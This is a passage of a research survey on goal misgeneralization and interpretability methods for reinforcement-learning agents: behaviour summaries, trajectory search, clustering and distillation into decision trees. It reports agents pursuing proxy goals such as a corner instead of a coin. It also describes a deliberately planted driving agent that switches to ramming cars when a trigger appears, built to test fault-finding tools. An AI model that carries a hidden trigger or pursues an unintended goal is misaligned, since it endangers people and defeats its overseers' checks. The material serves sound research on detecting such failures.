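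In scripted runs in a small grid, the test gave a probability above 0.999 that a script was an agent when it walked to the place where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.07 when a script wandered at random until it happened on a memorised path. The sums take too much computation in large environments, and it is hard to choose sensible prior weights over goals. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves open what counts as low reward.

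### CoinRun, mazes and keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning in 2022, using agents that learned simple arcade games from images. These demonstrations are now a historical baseline, and later experiments have refined several of the findings.

The first game was CoinRun, on which the corridor example is based, though its agent also has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got through the levels but usually ran past the coin. To estimate how often it might touch a coin by accident, they also measured how often it would have hit an invisible one. It hit visible coins more often, so it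 did not ignore them completely. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, and doing so in a larger share reduced it further.

The training levels were enough to predict that the agent might learn to reach the end instead of the coin, but not whether it would learn to move right or to go to the end wall. To separate these two possibilities, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and carried on through it every time. The critic's estimates, however, were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had trained together on the same reward but learned different substitutes for it, so a researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have been wrong.

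In a second game, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then retrained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Seeking the cheese was now better than seeking the corner even in training, so the ambiguity of the training levels can't fully explain the mouse's behaviour.

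The third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The agent also needed a key before every reward in training, which may have made collecting keys easier to learn than opening chests.

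### Rare levels and regret-based training

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether a few varied levels are enough, as the 2% result might suggest. They also presented a theorem that training for minimax regret prevents goal misgeneralization. For the test, they built three small maze games: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. In each game, they varied the share of training levels in which the intended and unintended goals required different actions, from one in 100,000 to one in 10. They then tested the agents only on such levels.

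With domain randomization, the standard training method, agents misgeneralised until the informative levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. Below these shares, they still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the unintended goal in the test levels, so incompetence does not explain their failures. Since the threshold differed tenfold between similar games, the 2% that was enough in CoinRun can't be a general rule.

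The regret-based methods keep a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and train on those. In the corner game, all of them generalised correctly when informative levels made up 1% of the original mix. The best method edited stored levels to make new ones and computed the best achievable return exactly. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of informative levels the researchers tried.

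The best possible return can seldom be calculated exactly outside such small games. The realistic alternative is to estimate it as the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. This failed in the chest game, where the level-editing method did worse than standard training. The agent rarely did well by luck on levels with few chests, so the estimate stayed too low. The agent's regret then looked small, and the method passed over the levels the agent most needed to train on.

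### The random seed

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a simpler possible explanation for the agent's preference for a yellow gem over a red line, which is that the gem was easier to see. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and used smaller mazes, which cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents. The first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

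They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial parameters and the levels it sees. Most agents strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When offered the gem and a green line, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Most agents were still good at finding their way. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

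The likely cause is that computers store images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel and earn the same reward. On a black background, an agent that relies on green will barely detect a red line, so it should choose both a green line and a yellow gem over it. The two preferences were correlated, with one accounting for 56% of the variation in the other, which leaves much unexplained. In a further batch of 512 agents, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

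Langosco and colleagues reported that their results held across several seeds, which fits with most agents behaving alike when tested with the red line. Tests with the green line showed differences between agents that the original test could not. A finding about one agent may therefore not hold for another trained the same way, and repeating the training a few times would usually miss a variant that occurs once in 512 runs.

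Brown and Young, whose model predicted maze agents' preferences from their training, found that a goal feature learned in the first stage of training can inhibit learning in the second. If an agent already pursues red objects and then trains to find a red cross, it learns to value the cross shape much less than it would if the colour were new. In their model, training raises an object's score only up to a ceiling, and the red colour has already raised the cross's score most of the way there. Swapping the two stages could change the final preferences significantly, but a version of the model that ignored the order predicted nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

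### Exploration without a reward

Some agents show complex behaviour without any external reward. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines why this happens in an algorithm called single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning. The agent has one target state, g, and receives no rewards, demonstrations or intermediate goals, but it still explores its surroundings systematically until it finds the target.

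The algorithm represents each state s as a list of numbers ψ(s), and each pair of a state and an action as another list φ(s, a). Training makes φ(s, a) similar to ψ for states that tend to follow after taking action a in state s, and dissimilar to ψ for unrelated states. The policy then favours actions with a high φ(s, a)·ψ(g), which measures how similar φ(s, a) is to the list for the target g.

Bastankhah and colleagues started with rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that asks what behaviour would be best given the agent's objective. They assumed that φ(s, a) settles at the average of ψ over the states that follow. The policy then maximises

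E[ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ²ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + …],

which is a return in which each state's similarity to the target acts as the reward. At the start of training all states have nearly the same representation, so every place looks like the target. In a simplified setting, the researchers proved that training drives the similarity of visited states to zero if the target is not among them. The agent therefore moves on to places it has not yet ruled out. Once it finds the target, similarity rises along the successful path and the agent returns to it.

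The researchers tested the analysis's predictions by intervention. They gave a patch in one room of a four-room maze the same representation as the target. The agent visited that room far more often, and made detours to the patch even on runs that ended at the real target. When they gave all the states in a room the opposite representation, the agent avoided the room and found another way to the target. This is strong evidence that similarity to the target's representation causes the behaviour, because the researchers changed the similarity directly and the agent's route changed as predicted.

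Finally, they built a small version without a neural network. It stored a list of numbers for each state in a table, and they told it in advance where each action led. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, it too avoided familiar states before reaching the target and favoured them afterwards. When they replaced the lists with a separate similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The exploration therefore depends on compact representations that states share, and does not require a neural network.

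Here the learning algorithm was enough to predict the behaviour, although researchers worked this out only after seeing the agent explore. Their explanation covers one algorithm on goal-reaching tasks. They observed that similarity rises along a successful path, but did not prove it.

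## Recorded runs: trajectory analysis and behaviour summaries

A simulator can produce thousands of recorded runs of a trained agent, too many for a person to watch. Much of the footage is uninformative, such as a self-driving car sitting in traffic for an hour. Researchers have built tools that pick out a few clips, search the recordings for a described event, or condense them into a diagram or a page of text. How a tool selects what to show strongly affects what people learn about the agent.

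### Choosing clips by what is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people the moments at which the agent's choice of action matters most. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, defines the importance of a state as the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

If an agent has three actions with Q-values of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the importance is 0.10, and even the worst choice reduces the expected return only slightly. If the Q-values are 0.90, 0.20 and −1.00, the importance is 1.90. Similarly, a driver who misses a turn in a city can often take the next one and arrive at about the same time, but missing a motorway exit may mean a long detour.

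The algorithm goes through simulated runs once, keeping a ranked list of the best clips so far and a buffer of the most recent steps. In the published tests, on the video game Ms Pac-Man, the list held five clips and the buffer held 40 steps. At each step of the game:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm adds the state and action to the buffer, dropping the oldest entry if the buffer is full.
2. It computes I(s) from the agent's own Q-values.
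3. Unless it accepted another state within the last 50 steps, it accepts this one if the list has a free place or if I(s) exceeds the lowest importance in the list. A full list loses its lowest entry.
4. Ten steps after accepting a state, it saves the buffer as that state's clip, which therefore shows 29 steps before the state and 10 after it.

After 50 games, the five remaining clips form the behaviour summary. The 50-step pause prevents overlapping clips, but it can also exclude more important states. If danger builds up gradually, the algorithm may accept a state with importance 0.8 and then skip one with importance 1.9 that follows 15 steps later, after the clip has ended.

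Important moments are often alike, and a viewer learns little more from five narrow escapes from ghosts than from one. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state in the list, and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. Suppose a full list holds two escapes, with importance 1.9 and 1.8, and one clip of Pac-Man eating a power pill, with importance 0.6. When another escape scores 1.7, the basic algorithm drops the power pill clip. The variant compares the new escape with an old one and leaves the list unchanged because the new escape is less important. This method needs a sensible measure of how similar two states are. Amir and Amir described each state by seven features, which are easier to compare than raw images.

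Viewers of these summaries picked the better of two agents more often than viewers of random clips, but one of the rule's weaknesses is that the score depends on the worst action even if the agent would never take it. A car on a narrow bridge could always steer into the river, so every moment on the bridge scores highly although the driver has little to decide. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, used a version that subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. Q-values of 0.90, 0.89 and −1.00 then give 0.01 rather than 1.90. That seems right for the bridge, but it also misses moments when a careless agent could easily make a serious mistake.

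The Q-values are also the agent's own estimates, so if the agent is poorly trained, they may not identify the moments a person would consider important. Weak agents are often the ones that most need inspection. When a separate critic produces the estimates, they may also be a poor guide to what drives the agent's actions, as in CoinRun.

Selecting clips by the gap in Q-values leaves out frequent habits with low stakes. The recommender overplays *The Final Countdown*, for example, but the gap is small because many other songs would do about as well. Clips also don't show how often their situations arise. Amir and Amir noticed that viewers sometimes chose an agent because of one specific event, and they suggest that summaries should convey how likely each situation is. The *Interestingness Elements* framework selects clips by other criteria, and *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement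 Learning* (2019) reports that users sometimes could not tell which part of the behaviour a clip was highlighting.

Finally, the algorithm can only choose from states the agent reached. Clips from CoinRun's training levels would therefore show an agent that seems to seek the coin. Saulières describes a method that uses an evolutionary algorithm to alter the starting state and produce more varied runs, but these may still not include the situation that matters.

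### Choosing examples that let a reader predict the rest

A summary could instead consist of examples from which a reader can work out what the agent does elsewhere. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treat this as a teaching problem. Let T be a set of k states with the agent's action in each, M a model of how the reader generalises, and π̂(T, M) the policy that such a reader would reconstruct. The aim is to

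maximise over T: ρ(π̂(T, M), π), with |T| = k,

where ρ measures how closely the reconstruction matches the agent's policy π. It is a measure of fidelity, with an imaginary reader as the surrogate policy.

Lage and colleagues compared two such readers. An imitator predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states. Their program chooses examples for an imitator by repeatedly adding the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states. A goal-inferring reader uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that would explain the examples, then works out the best actions under that reward. Each example rules out some rewards, through inequalities like those of Ng and Russell. For this reader, the program looks for the smallest set of runs that rules out every reward the full policy would rule out.

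Both kinds of summary were tested on simulated readers. In one environment an agent crossed a grid of coloured squares, and in another it chose drugs for a simulated patient with HIV. The table shows how often each reader correctly predicted the agent's action in states outside the summary.

| Environment | Examples chosen for | Imitator correct | Goal-inferring reader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
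| Coloured grid | Imitator | 63% | 20% |
| Coloured grid | Goal-inferring reader | 24% | 91% |
| HIV treatment | Imitator | 89% | 44% |
| HIV treatment | Goal-inferring reader | 76% | 91% |

Random guessing would score 20% on the grid, so examples chosen for the wrong reader barely helped there. When people took the test, some reasoned like the imitator and others like the goal-inferring reader, and the mix depended on the environment. A designer therefore needs to know something about the audience to choose the best examples. Even a reader who predicts every action correctly may have inferred the wrong reward, and so may mispredict the agent in a new environment.

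### Comparing two agents

Developers often want to know how a new version of an agent differs from the old one. Summarising each agent separately may not show this, because two competent agents are likely to rate the same states as important and act alike in them. Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm runs one agent, the leader, and computes at every step what the other would have done. When their actions differ, it saves the state and lets the other agent continue for a few steps, five in the road-crossing game Frogger and ten on a simulated highway. It then returns the simulator to the saved state, and the leader resumes until the next disagreement. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

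This can produce far too many disagreements to watch, so the algorithm ranks them by where they lead. It first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, since the two agents may use different scales. The value V of a state is the sum of both agents' highest rescaled Q-values there, and the importance of a disagreement is

|V(leader's last state) − V(other agent's last state)|.

Suppose the two agents assign values of 0.8 and 0.7 to the leader's last state, and 0.4 and 0.3 to the other agent's last state. The importance is |1.5 − 0.7| = 0.8. If one car overtakes on the left, the other overtakes on the right, and both end up in the same place, the importance is zero. A disagreement that matters to a person can also score close to zero if neither agent has learned to assign different values to the two outcomes.

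Five clips are a small sample, and coincidence can make them misleading. Amitai and Amir trained one highway agent to keep its distance from other cars and another to drive fast in the right-hand lane. The distance-keeping agent happened to be in the right-hand lane in all of its HIGHLIGHTS clips, and many viewers misjudged the two agents' preferences. Disagreement clips caused a similar problem in another comparison. An agent that had learned to leave a gap in front of it looked inconsiderate because its lane happened to be empty and it could drive faster.

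*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) describes a way to search for scenarios in which two agents behave differently, instead of waiting for one to appear in a recording. The search favours scenarios where the agents take different actions and end in states that are far apart. It can find rare differences, but it does not show how often they would arise in ordinary use.

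### Searching the recordings

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool that lets viewers describe what they want to see, whereas the methods above choose for them. A domain expert writes true-or-false tests, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car", and the program applies them to every recorded state. Viewers then use drop-down menus to specify how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The highway version allows 30,000 queries.

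The tool translates each query into a formula of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In this language F means "at some point" and G means "from now until the end". Suppose a user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, stops being behind one at some point, and finishes in lane 4. The formula is

lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4.

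The program converts this formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the recording state by state and stops at the end of a matching clip. A reversed version then reads backwards from that point to find where the clip began. The program reads the recording at most twice to find a match, so the search time grows in proportion to the recording's length.

To test whether the tool helps people find faults, Amitai and colleagues built a driving agent with a known fault. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen, then switched to a policy that tried to hit other cars. A user who suspects a particular trigger can search for it and watch what the car does next.

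The wording of the query affects what the clips are evidence for. The tool returns only clips that satisfy the whole query, so if the user specifies the end state, every clip will end there, even if the agent rarely does. To find out what the agent tends to do, the user has to leave the end state out of the query. To conclude that something triggers a behaviour, the user also has to look at similar situations without it. The tool displays at most four random matches at a time, so users have to do any counting themselves. Rachum and colleagues also point out that true-or-false tests cannot express matters of degree, so a user can ask whether the car was behind another one but not how hard it braked.

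### Grouping states and stretches of behaviour

Someone watching clips still has to notice the patterns in them. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) automates part of this with a diagram called an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

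Their method takes recorded transitions, discards those in which the current policy would have acted differently, and sorts the rest by action. It then looks within each group for a yes-or-no feature that makes a large difference to the expected return. The score for a feature f is

I_f = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁),

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the proportions of each. Suppose a door is closed in half of a group's states, with an average value of −6, and open in the other half, with an average value of −2. The score is (−6 + 2) × 0.5 = −2. The method splits the group on the feature with the largest score, ignoring the sign, and repeats this until every score is below a threshold. It gets the arrows by counting. If 30 of the 40 recorded transitions out of one group lead to another, the arrow between them carries a probability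 of 0.75.

Topin and Veloso tested their graphs on a production game in which making one item can use up others. With 15 items, the game has 32,768 states. Graphs built from a tenth of these states correctly identified whether a feature mattered to the agent in a given state more than 93% of the time. The graphs also predicted the agent's actions several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently correct when the game involved no chance, but when it did, they became gradually less accurate the further ahead they went. This tests fidelity directly because it compares the graph with what the policy does. The conditions were favourable, though, since the game had clean yes-or-no features and the researchers calculated the policies exactly instead of training a neural network.

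Grouping states by value can hide a distinction that the agent makes. For example, a robot might drive down a central aisle, then turn left with parcels for the west dock and right with parcels for the equally distant east dock. In the aisle, both kinds of parcel lead to the same action and the same expected return, so the destination scores zero and the method does not split the group. The graph then shows the robot turning left or right at random, although the parcel's destination was fixed from the start. Topin and Veloso used value because it is usually available for a trained agent, but their method accepts other measures.

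Their method needs someone to supply the features. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) instead work from raw sequences of states and actions. A neural network compresses each moment, along with what led up to it, into a list of numbers. That list is then replaced with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A second network predicts the coming states from these codes, and training adjusts both networks and the codebook to make the predictions more accurate. Each run becomes a sequence of codes, drawn from a codebook of 16 entries for a small grid game and 128 for more complex environments.

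Similar moments can still receive different codes, so the method next groups the codes into behaviours. It connects codes i and j with a weight of

w_ij = Count(c_i → c_j) + λ‖c_i − c_j‖²,

where Count is the normalised frequency with which code j follows code i, and the second term is the squared distance between them. A technique called spectral clustering then divides the network of codes where the connections are weakest. Rishav and colleagues intend the distance term to keep similar codes together, but the formula as printed appears to do the reverse, because codes that are further apart get a stronger connection.

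Finally, they train a separate policy for each cluster to imitate the actions recorded in it. To explain an agent's action, they find the policy whose prediction is closest to it and assign the action to that policy's cluster. They applied the method to recordings of partly trained agents and found 10 clusters for a simulated running cheetah, 12 for a grid game with lava and 10 for the submarine game Seaquest. Some clusters have an obvious meaning, such as crossing lava or refilling oxygen. But five of the 12 grid clusters are varieties of exploration, and one was hard to interpret by eye.

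Rishav and colleagues report that the assignments are accurate, but they support this with examples that look right. They did not test the assignments against behaviours known in advance, which they could do by planting one, like the collision-seeking policy in the ASQ-IT study. The procedure also picks a cluster even when none fits well, and it cannot separate clusters whose cloned policies predict the same action. For example, a step to the right may be part of exploring or of approaching a goal. Rishav and colleagues also suggest that the assignments show where the agent learned its actions, since it trained on the same recordings. A change in behaviour after removing part of the training data would be stronger evidence of this than a resemblance to that part.

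### Summaries in words

Language models can summarise recorded runs in prose. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 runs of each of seven agents in small grid games and used fixed rules to describe every observation and action in words. They gave each agent's log and a description of the game to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and asked it to summarise the agent's policy. They generated ten summaries for each agent and placed them in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They kept the summary that ranked fifth by distance from the centre, because the nearest summaries tended to be too general and the furthest too specific.

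The summaries describe patterns across many runs. One agent, which could see only a 3-by-3 area, reportedly followed the wall on its right, moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning. Another agent acted at random. It was a useful control because a language model with information about the task might wrongly attribute a purpose to its actions, but the summary described them as unstructured.

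To check the other six summaries, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. Three of them watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. Counting partial matches as half, the generated summaries covered 81.4% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 81.9% of the points in the generated summaries. All three rejected a statement that one agent frequently checks for walls. The agent received a view of its surroundings at every step and had no separate action for looking, so the log could hardly have supported that claim.

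The students had seen only a short video, so their agreement shows that a summary matches an informed viewer's impression, which may be wrong. Newer language models would probably write better summaries, but this check would have the same weakness. Counting is a stronger test when a summary includes something that can be counted. According to one summary, an agent usually finished in 15 to 25 steps, and its average over 500 runs was 20.25. According to another, an agent opens the red door before the blue one, and a researcher could count how often it does. Readers' approval is a poor substitute for counting, since people in the study preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS clips but were not significantly better at matching it to the right agent.

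### Summaries of teams

With a team of agents, even the order of events may be unclear. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, consider teams in which each agent follows its own policy, sees only its surroundings and shares no clock with the others. Each agent's record gives the order of its own tasks. Their algorithm combines these records into a Hasse diagram, in which an arrow from one task to another means the first came earlier.

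Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire, robot 2 rescues a victim, and the two then lift a beam together. The algorithm creates a node for each task and lists both robots on the beam's node. It draws arrows from the fire and the rescue to the beam, but none between the fire and the rescue, because neither robot's record shows which came first. To keep the diagram simple, it removes any arrow that follows from others.

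Boggess and colleagues proved that a diagram of one run shows all of each agent's tasks in the correct order. The diagram is therefore faithful to that run, but another run with the same policies may produce a different diagram. To describe the policies in general, they suggest simulating many runs and reporting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one.

Their system also answers questions such as "When do agents 2 and 4 complete task C?" It compares the points in the diagrams where this happened with the other points, and looks for the simplest logical condition that separates them. The answer might be that task A must be complete and task B may need to be, where "may" means that the order of B and C is unknown. "Must" overstates the evidence, because the system would give the same answer for a team that always happened to do A first, even if C did not depend on A.

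### Causes, rare events and units of behaviour

The cause of a single agent's behaviour can also be unclear. Suppose a warehouse robot slows down near people, who normally work only where the floor is yellow. The robot could be responding to the people or to the floor. If a few recorded runs include a person elsewhere or a yellow area with nobody in it, a query tool can find them. Comparing these runs with the others would help, although they may differ in other ways too.

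The cause may also come before the clip begins. The faulty driver in the ASQ-IT study kept trying to hit other cars after the trigger had passed. If the trigger occurred 30 steps before an important state, a HIGHLIGHTS clip with 29 steps of lead-up would show the reckless driving but not the trigger.

Recorded runs can easily miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in one run in 100, a sample of 50 independent runs will contain no example about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), and a 95% chance of recording it at least once requires 299 runs. These figures assume that later runs will resemble the recorded ones, so the old recordings can't be used to estimate these probabilities after the environment changes.

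The clusters that these methods find also may not correspond to anything in the agent. Rishav and colleagues adjusted λ until the clusters were easy for people to interpret, and they accept that other settings may also produce clusters that represent behaviours. Some clusters may reflect the environment more than the agent. Every submarine in Seaquest has to refill its oxygen, so recordings of very different agents could all yield an oxygen cluster. Conversely, a policy that simply heads for the nearest target could produce the separate Seaquest clusters for moving left, right and down. Deciding between these possibilities requires examining the network's internal activity, or changing it and seeing which actions change together.

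## Distillation: copying a policy into a readable model

A surrogate policy gives an action for every observation, whereas a behaviour summary leaves the reader to work out what the agent would do in situations it does not show. A researcher can therefore run the surrogate, compare it with the original policy in any situation and sometimes prove things about it. Researchers usually build a surrogate by distillation, which means recording the original policy's choices and training a simpler model to reproduce them. The simpler model is most often a decision tree, which chooses an action by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, such as "is the ball left of the paddle?".

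### Why plain imitation fails over long runs

The simplest kind of distillation, behaviour cloning, trains the copy only on recordings of the original policy. Suppose a copied driving policy steers slightly wrong and the car ends up near the edge of its lane. If the original always kept to the centre, the recordings contain no example of steering back, so the copy may choose a bad action that takes the car even further from anything in the recordings.

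Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, give a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in 2010. Let J be the expected total cost of a run of T steps, where each step costs at most 1. Let ε be the copy's error rate in the states that the original visits. Then

J(copy) ≤ J(original) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that a mistake can spoil.

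With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound on lost steps is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is uninformative because a run has only 100 steps. An error rate of 0.1% gives a useful bound of 10. The actual loss depends on whether the copy recovers from its mistakes. If it recovers from each one immediately, a 1% error rate loses about one step per run. If the first mistake ruins the rest of the run, the copy completes all 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366) and loses about 37 steps on average.

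Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). DAgger runs the copy, records what the original would have done in each state the copy reached, adds those actions to the training data and retrains. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the copy's mistakes lead to. Ross and his colleagues tested the method on steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and on playing Super Mario Bros.

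The bound for DAgger is

J(copy) ≤ J(original) + uTε + a term that barely grows with T.

Here ε is the training error on states that the successive copies reach, and u is the largest loss in performance that one wrong action can cause if the original policy takes over immediately afterwards. The table leaves out the last term.

| Method | Extra cost allowed by the bound | 1% error, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
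| Behaviour cloning | T²ε | 100 |
| DAgger, when a wrong action costs at most 1 | Tε | 1 |
| DAgger, when a wrong action can ruin the whole run | T²ε | 100 |

DAgger's theoretical advantage therefore depends on the task. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, dropping the pole loses all later reward. A wrong action can then lose as much reward as the whole run offers, so DAgger's bound is as uninformative as the one for cloning.

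### VIPER: giving more weight to costly mistakes

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) adapted DAgger to produce small decision trees. They argued that a copy should not be judged by the number of states in which it acts differently from the original policy, and showed why with an example. A row of states has a prize just off the path near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The original policy walks left and turns off the path to collect the larger prize. A copy that always walks left differs from the original in only one state but misses the turn and earns nothing, while a copy that always walks right differs in almost every state and earns nearly as much as the original.

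Their algorithm, VIPER, uses the original's Q-values to find the states where a mistake would be expensive. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset, and use the original as the first policy to run.
2. Run the current policy for a fixed number of games and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up the original's action in each of these states, and add the pairs of states and actions to the dataset.
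4. Draw a training set from the whole dataset, choosing each pair with probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return the original expects from state s.
5. Fit a new decision tree to this training set. The tree becomes the current policy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then test all the trees and keep the best.

The weight in step 4 equals the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS if the original always takes its highest-valued action. VIPER therefore draws a state that scores 1.90 nineteen times as often as one that scores 0.10, so the tree-fitting algorithm uses its limited number of tests to get the higher-scoring state right.

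When a network outputs action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. This assumes that the network makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If the network gives a harmless action a very low probability, the state still receives a high weight. VIPER's theoretical guarantee also does not extend to decision trees, because it requires a kind of learning algorithm that does not exist for them. The case for VIPER therefore depends on how well its trees perform.

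| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Original's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The returns in the first three rows are the highest possible. The cart-pole tree has a single test and two actions. For Atari Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of 10 games each. Bastani and colleagues also used DAgger with an ordinary count of mistakes, and needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to reach the same score of 21, about ten times as many as with VIPER. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

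The Pong network receives images, whereas the tree that copies it receives a few numbers extracted from them, such as the ball's position and velocity. This makes the tree's tests meaningful, but somebody has to choose which numbers to extract. If the network also responded to something else on the screen, such as the score display, the tree could not show it.

Li and colleagues changed how the tree itself is fitted. VIPER gives each state a weight but treats all wrong actions in that state as equally bad. If three actions have Q-values of 0.90, 0.89 and −1.00, the second is almost as good as the first and the third is far worse, yet VIPER counts choosing either as one mistake with weight 1.90. Their method instead gives the tree a penalty of 0.01 for the second action and 1.90 for the third. It also trains only on states that the original policy visits. They argue that DAgger's extra data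 can include states that the original would never reach, and that these still affect the tree's structure. Some rules in a tree trained on that data may therefore cover situations that arise only because of the copy's mistakes.

### Automata, programs and logical rules

A tree that reads only the current observation cannot copy a policy that depends on memory. Suppose a warehouse robot reads "east" or "west" on a parcel's label when it picks the parcel up, and turns left or right accordingly 50 steps later. If the label is no longer visible, the observation at the turn is the same in both cases. A finite-state machine can copy this policy because it has a small set of memory states and a table of rules for moving between them. Two memory states, "east parcel" and "west parcel", would be enough here.

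*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method for extracting such machines from recurrent networks, which have an internal memory. The method passes the memory through a bottleneck that rounds it to a limited set of values. A researcher can then run the network and list which value follows which. The machine will be unfaithful wherever the rounding merges two memories that the network treats differently.

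Short programs are another option. They can express formulas and conditions that a tree would need many tests to represent, but good programs are hard to find. Bastani and colleagues remark that the programs in an early study by Verma and colleagues did worse than neural networks even on cart-pole, though this is a brief comment about a rival method and not a controlled comparison.

Veronese and colleagues extract logical rules. They first define by hand a vocabulary for describing each situation, such as "a requested shelf is within one cell to the north" or "the robot is carrying nothing". They then translate recorded states and actions into this vocabulary and use inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for the shortest set of rules that produces the recorded actions and not the alternatives. In a simulated warehouse where two robots deliver shelves, one learned rule was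 that a robot should move forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

To measure how well the rules fit, Veronese and colleagues take the steps at which the agent chose a given action and calculate how often the rules also give that action. In the warehouse, the overall rate rose from around 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. So although the rules look sensible, they don't account for most of the robots' actions. Rules for picking up and putting down shelves improved the most, while those for moving and turning barely improved. The researchers suggest this is because a robot can move in many equivalent ways, for instance by turning left three times instead of right once.

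The rate covers only the steps at which the robot took a given action, so a rule that always recommended moving forward would score 100% for moving forward. The search for rules discourages this, since it also uses the actions that the robot did not take. A fuller test would also count how often the rules recommend an action that the robot did not take, and would let the rules control the robots to see how many shelves they deliver.

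### From screens with many actions to continuous control

VIPER's trees worked well on tasks with a few meaningful inputs and a handful of actions. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) attempted the Atari games Ms Pac-Man, which has 9 actions, and Road Runner, which has 18. They trained agents with three learning algorithms, using a network that compresses the screen into 16 numbers. For each recorded state, they calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for the agent's choice among those 16 numbers. They then grouped states with similar Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions.

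For each pair of clusters, Qian and Zhao's program finds a state about equally far from both centres. This gives 36 states for Ms Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner. An earlier version of the method, called SILVER, inferred the action in such a state from the nearby clusters, which becomes ambiguous with more than two actions. Qian and Zhao instead look up the original policy's action, then fit a tree or an equation to the results.

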